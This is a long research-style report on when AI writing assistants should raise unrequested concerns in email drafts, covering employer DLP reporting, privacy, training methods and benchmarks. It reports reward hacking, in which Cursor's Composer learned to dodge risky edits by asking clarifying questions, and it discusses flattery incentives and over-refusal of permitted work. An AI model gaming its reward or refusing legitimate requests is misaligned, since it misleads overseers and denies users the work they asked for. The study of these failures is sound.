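5. The employer can have an email describing the problem sent to people it chooses, as Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* explains.

According to Microsoft, the scan for policy tips in the Microsoft 365 version of Outlook covers only the first 4 MB of a message's content and up to 2 MB of attachments. New Outlook can't scan encrypted attachments or emails attached as files. The scan could therefore read the customer's address in the quoted thread, but not if the manager had attached the thread as a separate email.

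When administrators make senders wait for the check, they can set a maximum wait of up to 9,999 seconds, or nearly two hours and 47 minutes. If they enter a higher number, the "Send Anyway" button disappears, and Microsoft holds the message until the check finishes. Senders then can't skip the check, but whether they can override its result depends on the rule.

It is less clear what the employer records. Microsoft's *Policy Tips in Exchange Online*, an older help page, says that people who override one kind of rule see the notice "Your action will be audited by your organization." But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Making Sure that DLP Checks Outlook Classic Outbound Email for Sensitive Content* (2024) found that overrides in SharePoint and OneDrive created an audit record, including the reason the person typed, while overrides in Outlook did not. A sender at the time could therefore have expected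 a more complete record than the employer had. The site had reported the gap to Microsoft, which may have fixed it since.

If a rule uses a condition that policy tips don't support, Outlook applies the rule without showing the sender a tip. The manager could then break the rule without a chance to fix the email first.

### Who sees a warning

If a flag is wrong and only the manager sees it, the manager loses a few seconds. If the employer sees it too, the manager may have to explain the email to someone, and the flag may stay on record after everyone has forgotten the explanation.

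Reporting flags to the employer makes false alarms much more harmful. Suppose a needless private flag does 1 unit of harm and a needless reported flag does 5, while a justified flag does 9 units of good in either case. The threshold for speaking then rises from 10% to about 36%. If employers received every flag from the weaker address detector described earlier, about eleven blameless emails would come under suspicion for each forgotten address. The employer gets most of the benefit from these reports while the writers suffer most of the harm, so the employer may set the threshold too low.

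Reporting also gives a sensible writer a reason to keep early drafts from the assistant. If flags are private, the manager has every reason to let the assistant read a rough draft, since the worst result is an unnecessary comment. If the assistant reports what it finds, the manager has a reason to write the draft elsewhere and paste it in when it looks safe, or to phone Priya instead. The assistant then sees fewer early drafts, where it could have caught the most mistakes. Some writers would also delete harmless material to avoid a report.

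Employers still have a fair case for some reporting. The customer gave their address to the firm, not to the manager personally, and the firm may have to answer for a leak. A record may also make people think before they override a warning. But writers may decide not to send everything they draft. If the manager types the remark about Martin, sees a flag and deletes it, reporting the flag would penalise the manager for responding as the assistant's designers hoped. Employers that want reports should limit them to what people send, or try to send after a warning.

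OpenAI's rules offer only partial protection here. One root rule bars a model from enforcing laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. A model that follows it wouldn't tell the employer about the remark on its own initiative. The rule probably doesn't prevent reporting when the software company instructs the model to do it. It also can't prevent a separate DLP system from reporting the remark because, as OpenAI points out, the Spec describes the model and not the whole product.

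Before writers respond to a notice, the software should at least tell them who else will see it. If private and reported notices look the same, writers have to treat every one as if their employer might read it.

### Defaults and "do not show this again"

Most people never change a setting, so the default matters more than the range of options. A single switch for all comments is a poor choice, because a manager who turned off advice about tone would also lose warnings about prices.

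Setting defaults by type of concern makes more sense. An assistant could comment on conflicting figures, contradictory dates and other people's private details from the start, and on tone, style and balance only once the writer asks. Google's 2022 wording warnings were on by default, which probably made their mistakes more irritating.

If the manager clicks "Do not show this again" on a comment about Martin, "this" could mean that one remark, all comments on tone, or every comment in emails to Priya. The Spec distinguishes guidelines, which context can override, from user-level defaults, which need an explicit instruction. This suggests that the assistant should apply an ordinary dismissal only to that problem in that draft. Before switching off a whole category, it should ask "Stop commenting on tone?" and make the choice easy to find and reverse later.

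Serious problems may need an exception when a writer has turned warnings off. A manager who turned off privacy warnings two years ago probably wasn't thinking about the customer involved now. An occasional reminder that the warnings are off would be fair, as long as it isn't a way of bringing them back. Hiding a notice about an employer's rule doesn't turn off the rule, so any option to hide the notice should state plainly that the employer will still check the email.

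### The privacy cost of continuous reading

An assistant can only volunteer a concern about text it has read. If it checks a draft continuously, it processes sentences that the writer later deletes, including insults, confessions and complaints about a boss. Software that checked a draft every five seconds for ten minutes would read 120 versions, while software that checked only when the writer pressed send would read one.

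If the software checks the text while the manager writes and delays only the comment, it gets a much fuller record of how the manager got to the final version. How much privacy the manager loses depends on where the check runs, how long anyone keeps the text and who can look at it. A model that runs on the manager's own computer and stores nothing exposes far less of the manager's writing than an online service that keeps a log. Microsoft's DLP check relies on the company's online services, so it can't run entirely on the sender's computer.

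Simple checks could more easily run on the writer's computer, since adding up three prices or noticing a missing attachment doesn't require a large model. The software could run these checks continuously and use an online model only when the writer presses Send or asks for help. It would miss some chances to comment early, but the writer would gain some privacy.

The rules also affect people mentioned in an email. Software has to process the other customer's address to warn the manager about it, and that customer has no setting to change. Using the address for the check and then discarding it seems easy to justify. Keeping it in a list of detected addresses would create another place it could leak from.

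### The vendor's interest in being noticed

A company that sells a writing assistant has an incentive to set the threshold for raising concerns too low, because frequent comments remind people that the product exists. If the assistant stays silent for a month, the customer may wonder what the subscription is for, even if the silence was correct. The incentive is stronger if staff measure success by how many suggestions people see or accept.

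OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. A root rule also forbids models from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI or other makers of language models. Software companies can still promote their own products. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own goods, and the model should comply. An email company could perhaps instruct the model to mention problems that only its premium plan will fix. The Spec doesn't cover the badges and counters that the company designs around the model.

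Employers have their own reason to like visible warnings, because a dashboard showing thousands of prevented leaks helps justify the cost of the software. The total would be more convincing if the dashboard also showed how many warnings were wrong.

### The customer's address

The manager and the employer are most likely to disagree about the address in the quoted thread. The manager wants Priya to have the notes about site access today, but the employer wants to keep customers' addresses inside the firm.

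The model shouldn't refuse to shorten the email because of the address. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should assume the person has the right to use the file and produce the spreadsheet, and refusing counts as a violation. That person obviously knows the directory contains phone numbers, but the manager may have forgotten about the address. The assistant can follow the same rule by shortening the email and still flag the address.

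If the address is there by accident, a private flag lets the manager delete that line, keep the site-access notes and send the email. The assistant should flag the address before the employer's check runs, so that an honest mistake doesn't become an incident. An employer that wants to know how often this happens could collect totals without names.

Suppose instead that the customer has agreed to let Priya visit and the manager included the address on purpose. A private flag would let the manager carry on. An employer's rule that allows overrides would require the manager to type "customer agreed", which takes a few seconds and leaves a useful record if anyone complains. A rule that blocks the email would force the manager to remove the address or find an administrator, and Priya might have to wait because of a harmless line. Blocking could also cause frequent false alarms, because a rule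 that detects addresses may not distinguish the other customer's home from Priya's own site.

The employer should have the final say over whether the address leaves the firm. For a single address, letting the writer send it after giving a reason seems better than blocking it, but that wouldn't hold for a file of 5,000 addresses. The employer's authority shouldn't automatically extend to the remark about Martin. Although he is also an employee, a rule against unkind remarks would be wrong far more often than one about addresses, and it would give the employer a record of what its staff think of each other.

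The manager might also ask the assistant to rewrite the address so that the employer's check won't recognise it. The assistant should decline if it knows about the employer's rule, because the employer hasn't agreed to the exception and the customer may not have either. It can offer to remove the line or to help the manager write the reason for an override. OpenAI's rule against acting as an enforcer means the assistant shouldn't report the request on its own initiative.

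## Training a model to speak selectively

A rule such as "flag conflicting figures but leave tone alone" only helps the project manager if the model can tell when it applies. Developers can put the rule in a prompt, but prompting worked poorly in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, a study of short hints during conversations. A prompted general-purpose model had an F1 score of 0.14 for deciding when to speak, or 0.19 with four worked examples. The best small models trained on the task scored about 0.80. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the trained models had also learned patterns specific to that dataset.

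Nearly all the research on this kind of training is about group chats, video assistants, coding tools and household reminders rather than writing. It is therefore a better guide to what tends to go wrong than to what would work in an email program.

### Two decisions for every draft

For each draft, the model has to decide whether to comment and, if so, what to say. A mistake in either decision spoils the result. The two-model system in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* spoke at 84% of the moments that called for a hint, and 31% of those hints exactly matched the expected one. It therefore got both decisions right at only 26% of the moments that called for a hint (0.84 × 0.31). Requiring the exact wording is a strict standard, but testing only the hints would have missed the times the system stayed silent when it should have spoken.

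*PASK* (2026), which describes an assistant with a long-term memory, writes the goal of training as a sum over time:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left(R_{\text{help}} - \lambda\, C_{\text{intr}}\right)\right]$$

Here *R*<sub>help</sub> is the value of the help given at step *t*, *C*<sub>intr</sub> is the penalty for an unnecessary or badly timed interruption, λ weights that penalty, and γ gives later steps less weight. This is the same trade-off as the speaking threshold. The hard part is finding *R*<sub>help</sub> and *C*<sub>intr</sub> for thousands of real drafts, which requires labels (records of what the model should have done).

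### Where the labels come from

Users' reactions are the easiest labels to collect. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on them and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These labels come from people doing real work, but they cover only the suggestions that people saw. A busy manager may also dismiss a correct warning or accept a suggested comma without thinking.

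Experts can label when a model should stay silent as well as when it should speak. In *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three annotators reviewed records of computer activity and tasks that various models had offered to do. They could accept an offer, reject it, or reject all offers because the person needed no help. Such labels are limited because the annotator isn't the one being interrupted and doesn't know what the user knows. An editor could confidently label the case of the wrong total, but would have to judge the remark about Martin partly by personal taste.

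Recordings of experts at work avoid some of this. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) used recordings of human instructors guiding people through physical tasks such as assembly, with the instructors' remarks as examples of speaking and the time between remarks as examples of silence. But an instructor may have stayed silent because they didn't notice a mistake, and a model trained on the recording would learn to stay silent about it too.

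Labels can also come from a model that applies written principles. *ProactBench* (2026) suggests generating two replies with the same model, one ordinary and one guided by a written description of what useful initiative would look like. People chose the guided reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that didn't end in a tie. This method makes labels easy to produce, but if the guided reply is always labelled as better, a model may learn to add something every time. *ProactBench* recommends combining the pairs with data from real users on when they welcome initiative. A developer could also take principles from a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, though the labels would then depend on how the judging model interpreted it.

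Simulated users are the easiest kind to produce in bulk, but they may also be the hardest to trust. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 people with backgrounds based on US census data. Each persona had a week of activities and reacted to an assistant's offers, which produced about 100,000 training examples. Human raters called 67% of a sample usable and another 25% borderline. Much of what the trained assistant learned apparently reflected GPT-4.1's own preferences about when an assistant should speak. Its decisions about when to speak matched the simulated user's wishes 88% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the user, but only 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B.

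A simulated user can also be too agreeable. Lu and colleagues tested models as stand-ins for their annotators on 120 cases. GPT-4o approved every unnecessary offer and 97% of the cases where the assistant stayed silent when someone needed help. A small model trained on the annotators' decisions matched them 92% of the time.

### Why acceptance is a poor reward

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant can make one of two comments on a draft. Writers accept a comma correction 80% of the time, and it is worth 1 unit to them. They accept a serious concern, such as a wrong total, 30% of the time, but it is worth 30 units.

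| Comment | Chance of acceptance | Value if accepted | Reward if only acceptance counts | Reward weighted by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma correction | 80% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Serious concern | 30% | 30 | 0.3 | 9 |

Training favours comma corrections over the serious concern if the reward counts only acceptance. Weighting the reward by value makes the serious concern worth more than eleven comma corrections. Lu and colleagues used an unweighted reward, which gave 1 for every accepted offer and 1 for every silence when the person needed nothing.

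Weighting by value requires somebody to decide that the total is worth 30 and the comma 1, and a company that wants its product to seem active might choose other numbers. The 30% may also be misleading, because a manager who reads the flag, closes it and corrects the price by hand has dismissed the comment but benefited from it. A better measure for a flag would be whether the figures still disagreed when the email went out.

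Models can also exploit flaws in a reward. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. According to Jackson and colleagues, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. They changed the reward after noticing that it was editing less and less. A writing assistant with a similar reward might ask "Are you happy with the figures?" on every draft, since the question can't be wrong. Rewarding users' approval could also encourage the flattery about people's own writing described earlier.

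### Supervised examples that include silence

The simplest method is to show a model many situations with the right response to each, including some where it should say nothing. Lu and colleagues were early to do this with language models. They recorded people's computer use, had GPT-4o generate similar events, and built 6,790 training examples, about a third of which involved writing. In each example, the model either proposed a task or predicted that the person needed none.

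Training reduced the share of offers that were unnecessary from 62% to 50% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56% to 50% for Qwen2 7B, as judged by a model standing in for the annotators. The trained models almost never missed a need. PRISM later improved on these results by estimating separately whether the user needed help and whether they would accept it. Even the writing examples were about offering to do tasks, so they provide little evidence about finding faults in a draft.

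Supervised training can also make a model speak too rarely. *When2Speak* (2026) trained models to decide when to join a group chat. After supervised training, the models spoke at only 4.4% of the moments when they should have been silent, but missed 52.1% of the moments when they should have spoken.

The proportions in the data may explain this. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, only about 12% of the pauses in a conversation called for a hint, so a model that never spoke would be right about 88% of the time. Unless training gives the rare comments extra weight, a model could learn to stay silent. Kim dealt with this by centring every one-minute training clip on something the instructor said, so no clip was entirely silent. The trained model did much better than the original but still made only 23.5% of the instructors' interventions at about the right time.

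### Preference pairs and penalties

Preference training shows a model two responses to the same situation and makes the better one more likely. Kim had the supervised model try each clip ten times and scored the attempts on timing. The best attempt became the preferred response, and one of the three worst became the rejected response, provided that their scores were far enough apart. This gave 5,335 pairs. The training method, direct preference optimisation, then minimised this loss for each pair:

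$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\,\rho(y^{+}) - \frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\,\rho(y^{-})\right)$$

The preferred response is *y*⁺ and the rejected one is *y*⁻. The term ρ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating, β adjusts the strength of the preference, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

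The model matched 28.5% of the instructors' interventions, up from 23.5%, and 48.2% of its own remarks matched an intervention, up slightly from 46.7%. Its wording became slightly less similar to theirs. When Kim raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, the model matched 37.1% of the interventions, but it also produced more talk with little content, and only 40.1% of its remarks came at a suitable time.

These pairs compared a whole minute of behaviour. For an email, a pair could compare silence directly with a comment on the same draft. Dividing by length might then matter more, because silence may be a single token (a unit of text for the model), while a comment may be twenty or thirty tokens long.

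Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, lets developers penalise interruptions directly. *Pulse* (2026) tested this on agents that carry out long tasks and may interrupt when a request conflicts with something they remember about the user. A wrong interruption scored either 0 or −1.

| Score for a wrong interruption | Interruptions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
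| 0 | 557 | about 381 | about 176 |
| −1 | 346 | about 281 | about 65 |

The penalty raised the share of interruptions that were correct from 68.4% to 81.2%, and the agents' scores on two sets of tasks rose by nearly three points. But the penalty also removed about 100 correct interruptions along with 111 wrong ones. If a justified flag were worth nine false alarms, as in the earlier email example, that would be a bad trade for a writing assistant.

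The reward in *When2Speak* instead made its models speak up more often. Reinforcement learning reduced missed moments from 52.1% to around 20%, but raised false interruptions from 4.4% to around 21%. If the same rates applied to 1,000 drafts, 50 of them with a real problem, the model would catch 40 problems instead of 24 and raise about 200 false alarms instead of 42. The change would be worthwhile only if each additional problem caught justified about ten or more additional false alarms.

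### A gate before the comment

Developers can also train a separate classifier, called a gate, to decide whether the system should comment. If it should, another part of the system writes the comment. In *PASK*, the gate chooses between silence, a quick explanation and a slower response that draws on the assistant's memory. The decision is easy to adjust because a developer can raise the gate's threshold without retraining the part that writes.

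Running two models takes time, so *When to Assist and What to Suggest* trained one small model both to decide when to give a hint and to write it. The model has 16 layers, which process the text in turn. After the sixth or tenth layer, a classifier estimates whether a hint is needed. If the estimate is above a threshold, the remaining layers write the hint; otherwise, the computation stops.

The single model took 57% to 76% as long as two models of the same size. It gave exactly the expected hint at 29% of the moments that called for one, compared with 26% for the pair. People rated its hints about the same as the pair's, but roughly 0.4 points out of 5 lower than those from a system with a larger writing model. One person gave most of the ratings.

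These results depend on a language model's labels of when a hint would help. Even by those labels, 23.5% of the two-model system's hints came when it should have stayed silent. On recordings of real meetings, a trained gate did barely better than a simple baseline that used only observable metadata.

This kind of gate has another drawback for writing, because it decides before a comment exists. An assistant finds the problem in the manager's email by adding up the prices, and by then it has done most of the work of writing the comment. For emails, it may be better for the assistant to draft a possible concern privately and then decide whether to show it.

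### Adapting to one writer

General training can't determine how much comment a particular manager wants. Xuan and colleagues first trained a small model on their simulated population, then adapted it to each user without changing its weights. The second step works as follows:

1. The user accepts, rejects or ignores an offer, and can rate things like its timing or describe what would have been better.
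2. The system compares the model's internal activity when it reads the rejected response with its activity when it reads the user's description of a better one.
3. The difference gives a direction, which the system adds to the model's activity the next time it responds. Repeated complaints increase the strength of the adjustment, and it fades if they stop.

In the simulations, most of the improvement came from the general training. The average score for timing rose from 0.14 to 0.82 with general training alone, and to 0.88 with personal adaptation added. Statistical tests on new activities didn't confirm the gain from personal adaptation. Training on 100 personas instead of 10 helped, but going from 100 to 1,000 didn't, possibly because the extra personas mostly repeated the same preferences.

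In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. Those who used the adaptive version also rated it higher for trust and comfort than others rated a fixed version, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions. The participants judged illustrated everyday situations, not their own writing.

This method treats an ignored offer as a sign that the offer was flawed, although the writer may not have seen it. Learning from dismissed privacy flags would put strangers at risk, so adapting to each writer seems safer for wording, timing and comments on style.

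### Constant comment and excessive silence

A model that hasn't been trained to speak selectively will often comment too much. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, 65% of GPT-4o mini's offers were unnecessary, including some made when the person had only switched between programs. When it could revise each offer after feedback from the model trained on the annotators' decisions, that figure fell to 36%, but the share of needs it met fell from 100% to 55%.

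Evidence from October 2026 suggests that specialised training can go too far in the same direction. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, tested 12 models on live video, where they had to report events, warn of danger and correct people's mistakes. General-purpose models tended to repeat themselves. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave three or more warnings during 53 of 100 periods before a traffic accident. Models trained to be proactive tended to say too little. MMDuet2 gave no warning in any of those periods, and JoyVL gave none in 79% of them. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its chart and MMDuet2's score of zero support this order.)

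The division isn't perfect, since GLM-4.1V, a general model, was silent in 96% of all periods when it should have spoken. Still, it is striking that training a model to speak up could leave it unable to warn of a crash. Cui and colleagues suspect the training data gave silence too much weight compared with real responses.

They trained their own model with a changing weight that balanced the two, and its average score rose from 28.6 to 42.1 out of 100. They also added new data and reinforcement learning, so the weighting may not explain the whole increase. The score for helping people who were making mistakes in a task, the measure closest to flagging a fault in an email, stayed at about 9.

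Before this training, a writing assistant could raise too many concerns or too few, depending on whether the writer asks it to review a draft or only to shorten it. Its developers would need to train it on both kinds of request, because examples of one could make it worse at the other.

### A training recipe for the example email

A developer could combine these methods in the following way.

1. **Collect matched drafts.** One version of the email has the wrong total. Its twin lists a £2,000 management fee, which makes £12,250 correct. Another pair has either the other customer's home address or the address of Priya's own site in the quoted thread. The model then has to learn what makes something a problem, because both versions contain prices or an address.
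2. **Ask people for labels.** Several editors, and some people who send emails like this, mark each problem, how serious it is and whether they would mention it after a request to shorten. The developer keeps their disagreements as probabilities. The remark about Martin would probably divide them, while the total wouldn't.
3. **Train on examples with silence.** The model produces the shortened email and a separate list of concerns, which is empty for most drafts. Comments get extra weight so that the empty lists don't teach it to say nothing.
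4. **Add preference pairs in both directions.** For the wrong total, a flag giving both figures beats silence, a vague hint and an unrequested correction. For the twin with the fee, silence beats the flag. Silence wins about as many pairs as speaking does.
5. **Draft first, then decide.** The model writes possible concerns privately, and a gate estimates the chance that each is real. The developer calibrates the gate on ordinary emails, because the training set contains far more faults than a normal outbox, and then sets a threshold for each type of concern.
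6. **Keep some rules out of training.** Tang and colleagues exclude cases where a protocol requires the system to speak from the choice between speaking and silence. The fixed rules described earlier, about the possible suicide note and unrequested price changes, should likewise not depend on what the model learns.
7. **Learn from what happens to the problem.** After release, the reward depends on whether a fault was still there when the writer sent the email, weighted by its seriousness. With writers' permission, reviewers also check some of the drafts on which the assistant stayed silent.

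None of the studies above trained a model to raise unsolicited concerns in email, so the recipe as a whole is untested. Studies of physical tasks give some support for supervised examples and preference pairs, studies of conversation hints give some for gates, and studies of agents and group chats give some for penalizing interruptions. None of them tested the matched drafts, the private drafting before a gate, or the reward based on what the writer finally sent. The extra weight on comments is also a guess. Too little could produce another silent model, too much could make the model comment constantly again, and the video results don't show how much would be right for email.

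## Testing when a model speaks and when it stays silent

A test of unsolicited concerns has to catch models that comment too much as well as those that comment too little. If every test draft contained a fault, a model that flagged everything would get full marks. A model that never commented would get full marks on a test where silence was always right. Two measures in *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, have this second problem. Every bystander's remark in them is irrelevant to the assistant's task, so they can test whether a model ignores irrelevant remarks but not whether it would react to a relevant one.

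### Matched drafts

A better test uses matched drafts like those in the training recipe, where a single detail determines whether the assistant should speak.

| What differs | Comment | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | The items add up to £10,250, but the total is £12,250 | The list also includes a £2,000 management fee |
| Attachment | The schedule gives 28 March | The schedule gives 14 March |
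| Reader | The email containing the home address goes to Priya | It goes to the customer who lives there |
| Earlier answer | A goodbye letter appears in a new document | The writer has already said it is for this novel |

The model should pass a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. A model that always comments or never comments gets half of the drafts right but passes none of the pairs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) scores models this way on sound and flawed versions of engineering problems. With a warning in the prompt, five models solved the sound version and rejected the flawed one in a combined 39 of 45 cases.

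The version of a test in which the model should stay silent also shows whether it detected the right problem. *M-GATE* advises people who write its test sentences to correct the real error and run the sentence again. If the model still reports an error, it was reacting to something else. For example, an assistant that writes "please check your figures" under every price quote would seem to catch a wrong total, but it would write the same thing under a correct one. *ProAct* (2026) created ten of its 40 test cases by changing situations that called for a comment just enough to make silence right, so they still looked as if they called for one.

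Some planted errors should be easy to find, because people make plenty of easy mistakes in emails and a writing assistant ought to catch them. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, used a model to filter out errors that would be easy to find, which makes sense for a test meant to challenge strong models.

Some pairs are impossible to pass because the two drafts are identical, as they would be if the manager and Priya agreed on the fee by phone. Kikuta found a similar limit when testing whether models could guess a user's next edit. The best model's five guesses included the right request 57% of the time when the request added no new information, but only 18% when it did. One request that did add information was to say that the team's regular Monday meeting could host a training session, which had not come up in the conversation. Developers should keep identical drafts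 in the test, because such cases occur in real emails, but score them separately.

### Different requests, genres and readers

Testers should give the model each draft with several requests, such as "shorten this" and "anything wrong with this before I send it?", and also with no request at all. If the model mentions a wrong total only when asked to check, it can detect the problem but doesn't volunteer it. *Pushback in a Haystack* measured this gap with false statements. The request can make a large difference. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two fairly old models found 12.1% of the errors in manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when asked to verify the content.

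The test prompt mustn't reveal whether the draft contains errors or how many. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives the example of a passage with four grammatical errors. GPT-4o reported one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt suggested there were six, it listed six, but five of those were trivial or not errors, such as the spacing around punctuation. "Find the mistakes in this email" is therefore a poor prompt for testing a model on a clean draft, because it implies that there are mistakes to find.

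The right response to the same passage can depend on its genre or reader. "He is useless with anything involving numbers" might deserve a comment in an email to a client, but not when a character says it in a short story. A developer can turn one email into 96 test cases by combining four problems, two versions of each, three requests, two genres and two readers. Editors still have to label the cases, and the developer must keep them out of the training data.

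The test should also continue after the first comment. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants on phones, has a separate failure category for acting again after the user has said no. A simulated writer could dismiss the flag about Martin and then change another sentence, and the test would check whether the model raises the flag again.

### Precision, recall and the cost of mistakes

Three numbers summarise how well a model decides whether to speak:

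- Recall is the share of faulty drafts that the model flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.
- False alarms per 1,000 drafts is the number of needless flags that writers would see.

Suppose a test has 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty. Model A flags 90 of the faulty drafts and 180 of the clean ones. Model B flags 60 faulty drafts and 9 clean ones. As in the earlier email example, a miss counts 9 points against a model and a false alarm counts 1. Model A's 10 misses and 180 false alarms total 270 points, while model B's 40 misses and 9 false alarms total 369, so model A does better.

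In ordinary use, perhaps only 5 drafts in 1,000 are faulty. If each model's error rates stay the same, B now does much better than A, because A will miss half a fault on average and raise 199 false alarms, while B will miss two faults and raise about 10.

| | Model A | Model B | Never speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision, 100 faulty drafts | 33% | 87% | – |
| Cost, 100 faulty drafts | 270 | 369 | 900 |
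| Precision, 5 faulty drafts | 2% | 23% | – |
| False alarms per 1,000, 5 faulty drafts | 199 | about 10 | 0 |
| Cost, 5 faulty drafts | about 204 | about 28 | 45 |

The last column may be the most useful, because it shows that the model that scored highest on the test would be far worse than no assistant in ordinary use.

Using the symbols from the earlier base-rate calculation, the average cost per draft is

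$$9p(1-s) + (1-p)f$$

For model A this comes to 0.2 + 0.7*p*, and for model B to 0.01 + 3.59*p*. The two are equal when *p*, the share of drafts that are faulty, is about 6.6%, so A is the better choice only above that rate. If a developer publishes *s* and *f*, anyone can repeat this calculation with their own *p*.

Estimating a low false-alarm rate takes many clean drafts. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 flawed problems of one type and flagged none of the 20 valid ones. A model that wrongly flagged one valid problem in ten would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of 20. Even with no false alarms on 300 clean drafts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which is model B's entire false-alarm rate.

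A and B could also be the same model with two different thresholds, in which case the comparison would reflect the threshold more than the model. Fu and colleagues avoid this by comparing false alarms between systems with the same recall. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* instead limits how many false alarms each system may raise and compares what the systems catch within that limit.

An assistant that reads continuously also needs a time-based measure. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch live video, counts unwanted responses per minute during periods when the assistant should stay silent. It also gives no credit for silence when the software has crashed. Tests that count blank replies as successes can easily credit crashes by mistake.

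### Severity, tone and unrequested changes

Recall gives a misplaced comma and a leaked address the same weight, so the test also needs a score for severity. Suppose 80 of the 100 faults are minor and worth 1 point each, and 20 are serious and worth 20 points each, for a total of 480 points. A model that catches every minor fault and half of the serious ones has a recall of 90% but gets only 58% of the points. A model that catches half of the minor faults and all the serious ones has a recall of 60% and gets 92% of the points.

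Evaluators should also score each type of false alarm separately, because a single average can hide an increase in one type. *MARQ* (2026) describes a tool that checks engineering requirements, the statements of what a system must do. With Claude Opus 5, the tool raised far fewer false alarms about incomplete requirements, but its average rate of false alarms about incorrect requirements rose from 2% to 22%.

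The tone score applies to the assistant's comment, not the draft. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) rates the tone of feedback separately from its accuracy and from whether it is specific enough to act on. Separate scores matter because a comment can be polite but useless. One practical way to check the assistant's reply to an email draft is to show someone the reply for a few seconds and ask what is wrong with the draft.

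Unrequested changes are easiest to count when the text should stay as it is. *CLFEC* measures edits per 100 characters on text without errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 when it used one method of looking up reference material, and a system that had to list its planned corrections before editing made far fewer. For faulty code, *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how far a repair goes beyond the smallest one that works. Neither measure quite suits a request to "shorten this", which has no single smallest edit. A better measure would count how many of the draft's prices, dates, names and promises the assistant altered.

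In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models that were watching simulated calendars, messages and payments. They recorded whether each response was acceptable and, if not, they separately recorded whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too little or too much. The responses ranged from watching silently to alerting the person, preparing something, and acting. For a writing assistant, this roughly matches the range from staying silent to making an unrequested change.

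The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73% of the time. Of all the rejected responses, 61% were premature or excessive. Qwen3.8-27B never wrongly stayed silent, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only misses, but just 55% of its responses were acceptable. When responses came at the right time but still failed, alerts usually gave too little help and actions usually went too far. The researchers invented the scenarios, so these figures don't measure how common each failure is in real life.

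### PITCH, a test of timing

Finished drafts can't show whether an assistant would have interrupted too soon. The closest test of that is PITCH, published in October 2026, which covers group chats. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, took the message as given and tested only when a model would post it. They collected the data in four steps:

1. Groups of two to four people chatted for 15 to 25 minutes about research or about plans for a trip or event.
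2. Afterwards, they reread the chat and wrote factual messages that could have helped them, such as the price of a bus fare.
3. Each person separately marked the best point for each message and the range of points they would have accepted, or said that it shouldn't appear.
4. They then saw each other's choices and could revise their own.

The study produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgments from 89 people in 35 conversations. The researchers then tested 15 models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the live version, a model saw one turn at a time, decided whether to post the message now, and couldn't reverse a decision to post.

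| Who chose, and what they could see | Matched a participant's best point | Within a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Nearly all the badly timed messages came too early. In the live version, 46.4% of the models' messages came before any participant would have accepted them, and 1.0% came too late for everyone. The outsiders were too early 39.7% of the time, so the task is hard for people too. In 92.8% of their explanations for posting a message, the models argued only that it was relevant, and in 0.14% they considered waiting for a better moment.

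Part of this may come from asking a model the same question repeatedly. If a model wrongly decides to speak in 5% of checks and its errors are independent, it has a better than even chance of speaking wrongly at least once in 14 checks. An assistant that checks a draft every five seconds would make 14 checks in just over a minute, so it could interrupt often even with a low error rate per check.

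PITCH offers little evidence about whether a model should speak at all. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were that a message shouldn't appear, which isn't surprising, since participants wrote the messages to be useful. The messages also added facts to a discussion rather than criticizing someone's writing.

The same method would work for drafts. A developer could record consenting writers as they drafted emails, replay each draft to the model as it grew, and note which errors the writers later fixed themselves. A comment on one of those errors would count as a false alarm. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a small model playing a student. GPT-5.2, as the teacher, stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved anyway. When the teacher models could see the whole attempt and whether it was correct, they stepped in on fewer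 than 3% of those problems. A test that uses only finished drafts would probably make needless interruptions look much rarer than they are.

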